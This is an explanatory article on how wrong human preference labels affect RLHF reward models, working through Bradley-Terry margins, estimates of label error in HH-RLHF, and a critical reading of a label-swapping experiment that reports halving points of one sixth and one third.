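# How Many Wrong Preference Labels RLHF Can Absorb, and Why Standard Metrics Hide the Damage

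## How preference labels become a reward signal, and how many are wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same request and label the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer but could not write a rule for one.

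Some preference labels are wrong because the people who make them hurry, misread, lack expertise, or face two answers that are about equally good. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately reversed labels and found that reversing one sixth to one third of them halved the average preference margin of two small reward models, while the models' ranking accuracy fell by only a few points. To interpret that range, we need to know what a reward model learns from a single label and how many labels were already wrong before Wu reversed any.

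### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a standard example of the pipeline. About 40 contractors first wrote example responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into every possible pair, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response was chosen and which was rejected. The team then trained a reward model on these pairs.

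In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generated answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the policy's parameters to raise the scores. A penalty kept the policy close to the starting model, because a policy that drifts too far tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used it at Anthropic, usually with 16 samples, to produce some of the responses that their workers compared. Experimenters also use it as a substitute for full policy training because it takes less compute. In either use, human comparisons affect the result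 only through the reward model's scores.

### One pair, worked through

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) expresses the same assumption by setting the score difference equal to the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

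Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference, 1.5, is the pair's reward margin. The formula converts it into a probability of about 0.82, or odds of roughly 4.5 to 1. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

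loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the example pair, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the label were swapped, the margin would be −1.5, the model would give the recorded label a probability of only 0.18, and the loss would rise to about 1.70. Training pushes on the margin with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gives the recorded label, which is 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the swapped one. So on a pair that the model already ranks well, one wrong label pushes about four and a half times as hard as one correct label, in the wrong direction, and correct labels have the larger total effect by outnumbering the wrong ones.

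Researchers usually report one of two numbers for a trained reward model. The mean reward margin is the average score difference between the chosen and rejected responses over a test set, and the example pair would contribute 1.5 to it. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) defines pairwise accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. The example pair counts as one correct answer, and it would count the same if the scores were 0.51 and 0.50. Ouyang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.4% on the preferences of contractors whose labels were used in training, and 69.6% on those of contractors whose labels were not.

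The margin between two responses' scores also predicts how often labelers will pick the higher-scored one. Bai and colleagues checked how often their crowdworkers had done so at each margin and compared the results with the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. In a model that follows the curve, a margin of 1.5 means that about 82 in 100 recorded labels favor the higher-scored response. Because those labels include errors, a model can predict them well and still understate how much better the better response is.

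### HH-RLHF

Most experiments on wrong labels use a public dataset called HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), which came from the Anthropic project. The version Wu used has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. The way Bai and colleagues collected the data explains much about its labels.

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so training a reward model for harmlessness requires treating their pick as the rejected response.

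The team chose its regular workers by the quality of their writing, assuming that good writers would also judge well. It did not filter anyone by agreement with other judges. Workers could rate the strength of each preference, and the team dropped comparisons with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally.

The two responses often came from the same model or closely related models, which makes many pairs hard to judge. Shen and colleagues compared the text of paired responses numerically and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from various models with ratings by GPT-4. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) notes that most preference data show only weak preferences because developers sample both responses from one model. A near-tie pair is one whose responses are so close in quality that careful judges would often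 disagree about which is better.

### What "wrong" can mean

The simplest kind of wrong label is an accidental one. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread part of HH-RLHF and give an example in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. A user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The chosen response keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues call the label a clear mistake, and it probably is, although the user could have been asking for more board games.

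Labelers can also sincerely prefer a response that someone better informed would reject. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts, and observed that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines noisy preferences by this kind of error, as those that disagree with a ground truth such as the verdict of domain experts.

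However, experts do not always provide a consistent standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines expert ratings of AI responses on mental health. The intraclass correlation for one factor, the handling of boundaries, was 0.087. A value near 1 means the ratings depend mostly on the response, while a value near 0 means they depend mostly on the rater. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where reliable labels are most needed.

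Some pairs have no right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates label noise from preference ambiguity, such as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when it comes from the annotators' own beliefs and experience.

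The best measurements of this third kind come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In a sample of the diverging pairs, differences over length were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, were a cause in 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes. Yeh and colleagues found similar causes in the HH-RLHF pairs on which their own annotators agreed least. Subjective questions accounted for 28% of the disagreement, different criteria for 29%, and different thresholds for the same criterion for 37%.

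Some apparent differences in taste come from poor labelling instructions. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset paper, traced many disagreements between researchers and annotators to overly simple criteria for what counts as harmful. Over two months of quality control, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. At least in safety labelling, clearer instructions can remove much of the disagreement. But instructions can also produce agreement by settling a question on which people really differ, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that pooling labels determines which of several valid readings a model learns from.

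In their label-swapping experiments, Shen and colleagues exchanged the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with probability p, whatever the pair contained, and Wu reversed a randomly selected fraction of the training pairs. Random swapping is a fair model of misclicks. It is a poorer model of annotators who fall for fluent but false answers, because those errors are concentrated in certain pairs. It cannot represent real disagreement, because reversing a label creates an error only if the original label was right.

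### How many labels are wrong before anyone swaps one

Baseline noise is the share of labels that are wrong before an experimenter adds any errors. Nobody has measured it directly for a large dataset, since that would take a trusted second judgement on every pair. The published figures are indirect estimates from quite different methods.

A much-repeated range for the error rate of preference labels is 20 to 40%, which Gao and colleagues collected from earlier papers in 2024. Only one entry in their table covers human labels, and it gives 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The other entries give error rates for labels by AI judges (15% to just over 41%) and by reward models (about 21 to 37%). The range is a reasonable summary of how often one source of preferences disagrees with another, but it is weak evidence about human annotators.

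Agreement rates between people are more direct evidence of how many labels are wrong. Bai and colleagues described agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers as poor, at about 63%. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors and 77.3% among a separate group who had produced no training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers and labellers agreed 77% of the time in earlier OpenAI work on summarisation.

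An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate, because two people can agree by both being wrong. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2, so 63% agreement implies that about 24.5% of labels are wrong. As a check, 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63.

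| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors outside the training group (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| InstructGPT training contractors (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| Anthropic researchers and HH-RLHF crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 24.5% |
| New online participants and existing HH-RLHF labels (Wu) | 56.1% | 32.5% |

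The assumptions behind the last column are weak, particularly for HH-RLHF. The 63% is the agreement rate between researchers and crowdworkers, who may not make errors equally often. The crowdworkers' error rate would be 37% if the researchers were always right, and below 24.5% if the researchers made more errors than the crowdworkers.

Annotators may also share errors. When both believe the same confident falsehood, their agreement lowers the computed error rate even though both are wrong, so the true rate is higher than the computed one. The computed rate is also too low when some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, annotators always label some pairs correctly and guess at random on the rest. Agreement of 63% would then mean that they guess on 74% of the pairs and have an overall error rate of 37%. However, a random choice between two equally good answers probably shouldn't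 be called an error.

The sample is also small, with labels compared on only about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspected that these were unrepresentative, because their reward models also scored several points lower on them than on the full test set. With a sample this small, chance alone means the implied error rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 30%.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the noise in HH-RLHF much higher, at 38.97%, in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, software that compares each recorded label with a trained classifier's predictions and flags labels that are implausible given those predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. No person rechecked the labels for this estimate, so any classifier errors carry over into it.

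Another reason to doubt that 39% of the pairs are mislabelled is that the software seems to have judged each response on its own, as good or bad, since the number of samples is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means only that the other response in the pair was preferred. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one would therefore look mislabelled, even though the pair's label is right.

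The rest of the table fits this explanation. SHP, which compares Reddit replies, comes out at 47.77%. The three datasets that rate each response on a scale are far lower: HelpSteer at 3.58%, UltraFeedback at 6.09% and PKU-SafeRLHF at 1.44%. These low figures may be too low, because a classifier can easily learn a consistent fault as if it were a real pattern. Wu recalls a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that somebody found by hand months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

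Two other studies support the view that HH-RLHF is noisier than most preference datasets, but neither gives a usable error rate. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each HH-RLHF pair four times. In some pairs it reliably preferred the rejected response, and in others it split two against two. They also found pairs with an empty response or two identical ones, where no label could be right. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence sooner as more labels were swapped than models trained on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF did, and suggested that this was because HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with.

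Around a quarter therefore seems the most defensible single figure for the label error rate in HH-RLHF, though the true rate could well be higher or lower. Wu starts from the same 63% agreement but arrives at a baseline error rate of only 10 to 15%, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Two equally careful annotators with error rates in that range would agree on 75 to 82% of pairs. If only 10 to 15% of the dataset's labels were wrong, the Anthropic researchers would have had to be wrong about a third of the time for agreement to fall to 63%. If the true rate is closer to a quarter, Wu's training data had about twice as many wrong labels as Wu assumed, even before the deliberate swaps.

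## What random label swaps do to an ideal reward model

An ideal reward model has unlimited labels for every pair of responses, sets each pair's margin separately, and reaches the exact minimum of its training loss. No real reward model comes close to this, but the ideal is a useful reference because we can work out the exact effect of random swaps on it with a few lines of algebra. Any departure from that result in a real model's behavior must have some other cause.

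### The swap formula

Let q be the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B. An experimenter then swaps each label with probability ε, whatever the pair contains. A recorded label can favor A in two ways. Either the labeler chose A and the label stayed as it was, or the labeler chose B and the swap reversed it. Adding the two probabilities gives

q′ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

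With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, for example, 74% of recorded labels favor A.

The ideal model ends up predicting exactly q′. Labels for A raise the model's probability p for A, and labels for B lower it. These effects balance when q′(1 − p) = (1 − q′)p, which means p = q′. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with the same logistic loss but without a separate reward model.

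Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the order of the two responses:

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½)

While ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so q′ stays on the same side of one half as q. The ideal model would therefore score the same response higher in every pair as it would without swaps, whether the swap rate is 10%, 30% or 49%. At 50% the labels carry no information about which response people prefer, and above 50% the model learns the reverse of their preferences.

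If a random share b of labels is wrong before any deliberate swaps, the factor becomes (1 − 2b)(1 − 2ε), and the total share of wrong labels is b + (1 − 2b)ε. This total is smaller than b + ε because some swaps correct wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong at random, swapping one sixth of all labels would raise the total to one third, and swapping one third would raise it to about 42%.

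The formula also covers some errors that look one-sided. Suppose labelers err 10% of the time when the better response is on the left and 30% of the time when it is on the right. If the display order is random, every pair has the same 20% overall error rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) states a general version of this equivalence, intended for labelers who favor one model's answers regardless of quality. That application seems doubtful to the extent that such errors fall only on pairs where the favored model did worse. The error rate on those pairs can exceed one half even when the average is low, and their order then reverses.

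### How far the margins shrink

The ideal model fits a margin equal to the log-odds, ln(q′/(1 − q′)). The table lists this margin for a near-tie pair, a fairly clear pair and a very clear pair, along with the limit for a pair on which everyone agrees.

| True probability q | No swaps | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | Swap rate that halves the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
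| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | – |

Pairs with clear preferences lose the largest share of their margin. At a swap rate of 0.2, the near-tie pair keeps 59% of its margin, the pair with q = 0.9 keeps 48%, and the pair with q = 0.99 keeps only 29%. A margin of 4.60 means that only one label in 100 goes the other way, so even a few swaps shrink it sharply. In the near-tie pair, 40 labels in 100 already go the other way, so some extra disagreement changes little. For pairs very close to a tie, the margin shrinks to about 1 − 2ε times its original size.

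The last column is ε = h(1 − h), where h is the probability that corresponds to half the original margin. This formula comes from setting q′ equal to h and solving for ε. When q is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, and halving their logarithm gives odds of 3 to 1. So h is 0.75 and the halving point is 0.1875.

The product h(1 − h) can't exceed 0.25, so in the ideal case a swap rate of 25% is enough to halve the margin of any pair, and hence the mean margin of any mix of pairs. Baseline noise doesn't raise this limit, because it only changes the starting value of q. The ED50 is the swap rate that halves the mean reward margin. Wu measured ED50s of 16.3% and 32.6%, and the second exceeds the 25% limit for an ideal model.

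Swaps also put a ceiling on the margins. When q is 1, q′ is 1 − ε, so no fitted margin can exceed

ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The ceiling is 1.61 at a swap rate of one sixth and 0.69 at one third, or odds of 5 to 1 and 2 to 1. Near the ceiling, the ideal model gives clear and overwhelming preferences almost the same margin. Pairs with q = 0.9 and q = 0.99 have margins of 2.20 and 4.60 without swaps, but 0.55 and 0.68 at a swap rate of one third. The sign of the margin still shows which response is better, but most of the information about how much better is lost.

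### The cost in labels

When labels are limited, swaps also make it harder to find out which response people prefer. For the near-tie pair with q = 0.6, the usual normal approximation shows that the majority will favor the better response with 95% probability after about 65 labels without swaps, 150 at a swap rate of one sixth, and 600 at one third.

These numbers follow a general rule. Swapping multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, but each label remains about as random as before. Averaging n labels reduces the random error in proportion to 1/√n, so making up for a weaker signal takes more labels by a factor of

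1/(1 − 2ε)²

Random swaps multiply the number of labels needed by 2.25 at a swap rate of one sixth, by 9 at one third, and by 25 at 0.4. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, finds the same pattern in reinforcement learning from comparisons without a reward model, where independent flips scale the expected signal by 1 − 2ε but don't reduce the variance of each label. The multiplier is larger for clear pairs, about 4.5 at one sixth when q is 0.9, but such pairs need very few labels to begin with.

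HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs. By this factor, swapping one sixth of the labels leaves the dataset about as useful for judging near-ties as 71,000 unswapped pairs, and swapping one third leaves it about as useful as 18,000. These estimates are rough because HH-RLHF usually has only one label per pair, so labels can average out only across different pairs that the reward model treats as similar.

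Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for whole policies in *Provably Robust DPO*. They prove that the estimation error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The guarantee is for a corrected loss that uses the true flip rate, and the sample-size calculation also assumes a log-linear policy, so neither applies directly to an ordinary reward model.

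In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) present experimental evidence that noise can average out. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model, which stands in for true preferences. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on its labels and measured how much optimising against each proxy could raise the gold reward. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data.

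In the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the gold scores, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking. The same growth pattern persisted, but R² fell from about 0.99 to between 0.95 and 0.96. The researchers suggest that more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

The experiment suggests that a large share of contradictory labels can mainly increase the amount of data needed. It doesn't show that reward models tolerate swapping a third of the labels, because Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on near-ties and is exactly the randomness that the logistic loss assumes. In the swap formula, those labels have ε = 0 and q between 0 and 1, so their margins don't shrink.

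The swaps may reduce reward only modestly. If uniform swaps only divided the effective number of comparisons by nine, √(log M) would fall by about 9% from its value at 300,000 comparisons. But the fitted curves also contain a constant term, so the actual reward could fall by a larger percentage.

### Shrunken margins do not add up

So far each pair has had its own margin. A real reward model gives each response a single score, so margins must add up. If A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 more than C, A must score 4 more than C.

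Swapped labels break this rule. At ε = 0.2, a true margin of 2 becomes 0.99, and a true margin of 4 becomes 1.32. The two steps from A to C add up to 1.97, but the labels comparing A and C directly imply 1.32. No set of scores can produce both margins. If all three pairs occur equally often, the best-fitting scores give margins of 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58, which are wrong for every pair even with unlimited labels.

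The order of A, B and C stays the same in this example, but label swaps can change the order in other cases. Suppose four responses have true scores of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and people compare only three of the six possible pairs.

| Response | True score | Compared with | Fitted score at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | B and Y | 0 |
| B | 2 | Z and X | 0.99 |
| X | 4 | B | 1.97 |
| Y | 5 | Z | 1.36 |

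The model fits all three compared pairs perfectly and orders each correctly. But it ranks X above Y, which people would prefer about 73% of the time. X's score comes from two moderate margins, which the swaps each shrink by half, while Y's comes from one large margin, which they shrink by almost three quarters. Without swaps, the same three comparisons would recover all four scores exactly.

More labels on the same pairs can't correct this error. Direct comparisons of X and Y fix the order only once people make them about 0.27 times as often as they compare each of the other three pairs.

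Something similar could happen with responses that are never compared directly, as is usual in preference datasets. A reward model compares them by the features it has learned to value, such as accuracy or politeness. If it learns the value of each feature from pairs that differ only in that feature, random label swaps will make it undervalue one large advantage relative to several moderate ones.

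Uniform swaps leave the order of the scores unchanged in at least one case, where every pair among a set of responses occurs equally often, labels are unlimited, and the model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the logistic loss, each response's predicted number of wins equals its recorded number, so a response with more recorded wins must have a higher score. Uniform swaps change every response's expected share of wins from w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which preserves the order of the shares. Aouad and colleagues use a related idea in one proof, where they compare every pair in a fixed set once and rank the responses by their share of wins.

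Nishimori and colleagues prove a more general guarantee. The exact minimiser of the logistic loss, and of many other losses, orders all responses correctly if two conditions hold. In each pair, the response with the higher true reward must be more likely to be preferred, and every pair must have some chance of appearing in the data. Under their assumptions, a correct order is enough for the trained policy to improve on its starting point.

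Uniform swaps below 50% satisfy both conditions. But the proof also requires a single set of scores that reaches the lowest possible loss on every pair, which generally doesn't exist once Bradley-Terry labels are swapped. The four-response example would meet both stated conditions if the missing pairs appeared very rarely, and X would still score higher than Y.

Even without swaps, a model's error depends on which responses people compare. Li and Shrotriya (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, show this for data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their error bounds depend on how well the comparisons connect the items, the largest gap between items and the number of samples. More data reduces this sampling error, but no amount of data removes the error that swaps cause in the four-response example.

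### When a better ranking has a higher loss

Real training also stops short of the exact minimum, and on swapped labels a model with a better ranking can have a higher loss. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that the swap rate is 0.2, and that a model ranks every pair correctly with the same margin m. Its average loss on the swapped labels is

ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.2m

The loss is lowest when the margin m is at the ceiling of 1.39, and it rises for larger margins. Once m exceeds about 3.3, even a model that ranks every pair correctly has a higher loss than one that gives every response the same score, which has a loss of 0.69.

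In *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, Haddad (2022) proves a general result of this kind for search systems that rank documents. Haddad calls a loss order-preserving if label noise multiplies the difference in loss between any two scoring functions by the same constant. The logistic loss is not order-preserving, and neither is RankNet, which applies the logistic loss to pairs as a reward model does. The proof multiplies the scores of a perfect scoring function by ever larger numbers. Its loss on correct labels approaches zero, but its loss on wrong labels grows without limit, until a random scoring function with bounded scores has a lower total loss.

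"Order" here means which scoring function has the lower loss, not the order of the documents, so the proof does not mean that training on noisy labels must produce a wrong ranking. Haddad points out that a model that estimates the noisy probabilities exactly still ranks correctly. The proof also requires scores that can grow without limit. It places the noise on the relevance labels of single documents, but the calculation above shows that swapped pair labels have the same effect.

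The result matters most when developers choose between imperfect models, for instance by keeping the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs whose labels are also noisy. They may then reject a better-ranking model because its margins are too large. To avoid this problem, Haddad and Nishimori et al. both propose symmetric losses, for which the losses at a margin and at its negative always sum to the same constant.

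### Limited models, small datasets and memorised labels

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, split a neural reward model's error into two parts, one from having a finite sample of labels and one from using a network that can't represent the true reward exactly. The ideal model has neither. Random swaps increase the first part because more labels are needed to reach the same accuracy. They also shrink the margins so that they no longer add up, which works much like the second part, since even a network that could represent the true scores can't represent the shrunken margins. Luo and colleagues also prove tighter bounds for data in which labelers clearly favor the best response on most prompts, but swaps make every preference less clear.

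A large network that sees the same labels many times can fail in a different way, by memorising each label, including the swapped ones. Its predictions for the training pairs then approach 0 or 1 instead of q′, and correct labels no longer outweigh wrong ones on similar pairs.

Nishimori and colleagues found that a small reward model's accuracy fell steeply as more labels were swapped, although an ideal model's accuracy would not have changed. They built 10,000 training pairs from images of handwritten digits, with labels that tended to favor the larger digit, and trained a small network on them for 100 passes with the logistic loss.

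| Swap rate | Measured accuracy (Nishimori and colleagues) | Accuracy if each prediction copied one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 58.0% |

The last column shows the calculated accuracy of a model that memorises. The calculation assumes that each test prediction follows the label of one similar training pair, so swapping that label reverses the prediction. An accuracy of a then becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)a, which is the swap formula again. The calculated figures are within about one percentage point of the measured ones at every swap rate.

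This match doesn't prove that the network memorised its labels, and Nishimori and colleagues did not test whether it did. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because a symmetric loss reached 82.2% on the same task at a swap rate of 0.3. Wu and Aouad and colleagues each trained their reward models for a single pass over the data, which gives a network much less opportunity to memorise individual labels.

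## The experiment behind the one-sixth to one-third figure

Wu's range comes from training two reward models many times on HH-RLHF, with different shares of the labels reversed. The same paper reports a study in which most annotators failed to notice that someone had switched their choices. The training experiment tests how such switches could affect a reward model in the simplest case, where the switched pairs are random.

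### Two models and five swap rates

Wu started from two pretrained language models. DeBERTa-v3-base has 86 million parameters and is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once. Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion parameters and is a decoder, which reads from left to right like the models behind chatbots.

For each model, Wu swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Training involves some randomness, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same labels produce slightly different models. Wu therefore trained DeBERTa with five random seeds at every swap rate and Gemma with three, for a total of 40 models. Wu trained another 16 with swaps aimed at particular kinds of pairs.

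Every run made one pass through the data, in about 3,350 updates of 48 pairs each. DeBERTa's learning rate was twice Gemma's, so the models differ in training as well as in size and type.

### What the swaps changed

DeBERTa's mean reward margin fell steadily as the swap rate rose. Wu estimates that it reached half its original value at a swap rate of 16.3% (± 0.4), while Gemma's reached half at 32.6% (± 3.2). These two ED50 values are the "one sixth" and "one third" of the range. Pairwise accuracy fell much more slowly:

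| Swap rate | Drop in DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy | DeBERTa's preference flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Wu does not say which model the accuracy drops come from, but it is presumably DeBERTa, the only model run with five seeds, as the drops were. Gemma showed the same general pattern, but Wu states no accuracy drops for it. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to chance at a swap rate of 50%, which implies it was about 67% without swaps. At the halving point of 16.3%, it had lost only about two percentage points.

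The preference flip rate is the share of test pairs on which a model trained with swapped labels and a model trained without them prefer different responses. It changes more than accuracy does because some flips turn a wrong answer into a right one. At a swap rate of 10%, the flip rate was 11.3% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of test pairs went from right to wrong and about 5.2% went from wrong to right.

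Some of those flips would probably have happened without the swaps, because two models trained on identical labels with different seeds also disagree on close pairs. Wu gives no flip rate for that comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 11.3% comes from the swaps. The later rise to 20.4% and then 43.7% is easier to attribute to them. Two unrelated rankings would differ on half of all pairs, and the rate at 50% swaps may have stayed below that because both models tended to score longer answers higher.

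The margin had already fallen at a swap rate of 10%, so damage begins before the ED50. Wu also compared the margin of each test pair before and after the swaps, and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. This effect size was 0.36 at a swap rate of 10% and 0.45 at 50%, where the labels contained no information. The value at 10% shows a clear shift well before the margin halved. Its similarity to the value at 50% doesn't mean that the first 10% of swaps caused most of the damage, because the changes also became more variable as they grew.

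Most of that shift was a loss of confidence. Without swaps, the model ranked 39% of test pairs correctly with high confidence, but at 50% swaps it did so for almost none. The share it ranked wrongly with high confidence did not increase.

### How Wu calculated the halving points

None of the tested swap rates halved the margin exactly, so Wu fitted a curve to the mean margins at the five rates and read off the halfway point. The name ED50 comes from pharmacology, where it refers to the dose that produces half of the full effect. Wu's curve is a sigmoid, a falling S shape:

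m(ε) = m₀ / (1 + exp(k(ε − ED50)))

Here ε is the swap rate, m₀ is the measured margin without swaps, and k controls how steeply the curve falls. When ε equals ED50, the exponential is 1 and the margin is m₀/2. Wu held m₀ fixed and fitted k and ED50 to the measurements separately for each seed. The ± figures are the standard deviations of ED50 across seeds.

Both estimates lie between tested swap rates, DeBERTa's between 10 and 20% and Gemma's between 30 and 50%. They therefore meet a basic rule for drug tests in the Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, which calls for at least one tested dose on each side of a reported halving point. Interpolating this way is safer than extending a curve beyond the data.

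*Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation* (Sebaugh, 2011) sets a stricter rule. When a halving point is measured against a fixed baseline, as it is here, Sebaugh recommends at least two doses on each side of it. Gemma doesn't meet this standard because 50% is the only swap rate tested above its halving point. DeBERTa meets it only if the runs without swaps count as a dose. With no measurements between 30 and 50%, Gemma's exact halving point depends heavily on the curve shape Wu assumed.

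That shape can't be quite right. The sigmoid approaches m₀ only at swap rates far below zero, which are impossible, so at a swap rate of zero it must fall below the margin Wu measured there. It also never reaches a margin of zero, although an ideal model's margin is zero at a swap rate of 50%. Pharmacologists usually avoid the first problem by plotting the response against the logarithm of the dose, which puts a dose of zero infinitely far to the left.

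The curve's wrong shape seems to matter little, however. Fitting the same curve to the ideal model's margins at the same five swap rates gives an ED50 of 24.6% for near-tie pairs, whose true halving point is 25%. For pairs on which 90% of labelers agree, it gives about 20%, compared with a true value of 18.75%.

The small number of tested rates is a bigger concern. In one drug–protein experiment, *MSstatsResponse* reduced the number of doses from nine to five and then four, and the confidence intervals of a standard sigmoid fit became increasingly wide and unstable. Wu's curve has two adjustable parameters instead of the standard four, so it should be less fragile. But the ± figures measure only the variation between seeds, not the uncertainty about the curve between the tested rates.

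Three seeds also give a poor idea of how much training runs vary. The one-third figure for Gemma is much rougher than the one-sixth figure for DeBERTa. Standard 95% confidence intervals based on Wu's means and standard deviations are about 25 to 41% for Gemma and 15.8 to 16.8% for DeBERTa.

### Why Gemma's halving point is surprising

DeBERTa's ED50 is within the 25% limit for an ideal reward model, but Gemma's is above it. At a swap rate of 30%, an ideal model keeps at most 40% of its margin, while Gemma's fitted curve is still above 50%.

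An ideal model could produce DeBERTa's result, but the match isn't close. For the ideal margin to halve with 16.3% of labels swapped, about 94% of the original labels on a typical pair would have to agree. If one label in eight was wrong at random before any swaps, agreement could not exceed 87.5% on any pair, and the margins would halve at about 20% or later. The 16.3% figure fits better if the original errors fell mostly on near-ties, because agreement could then be very high on clear pairs, which contribute most to the mean margin.

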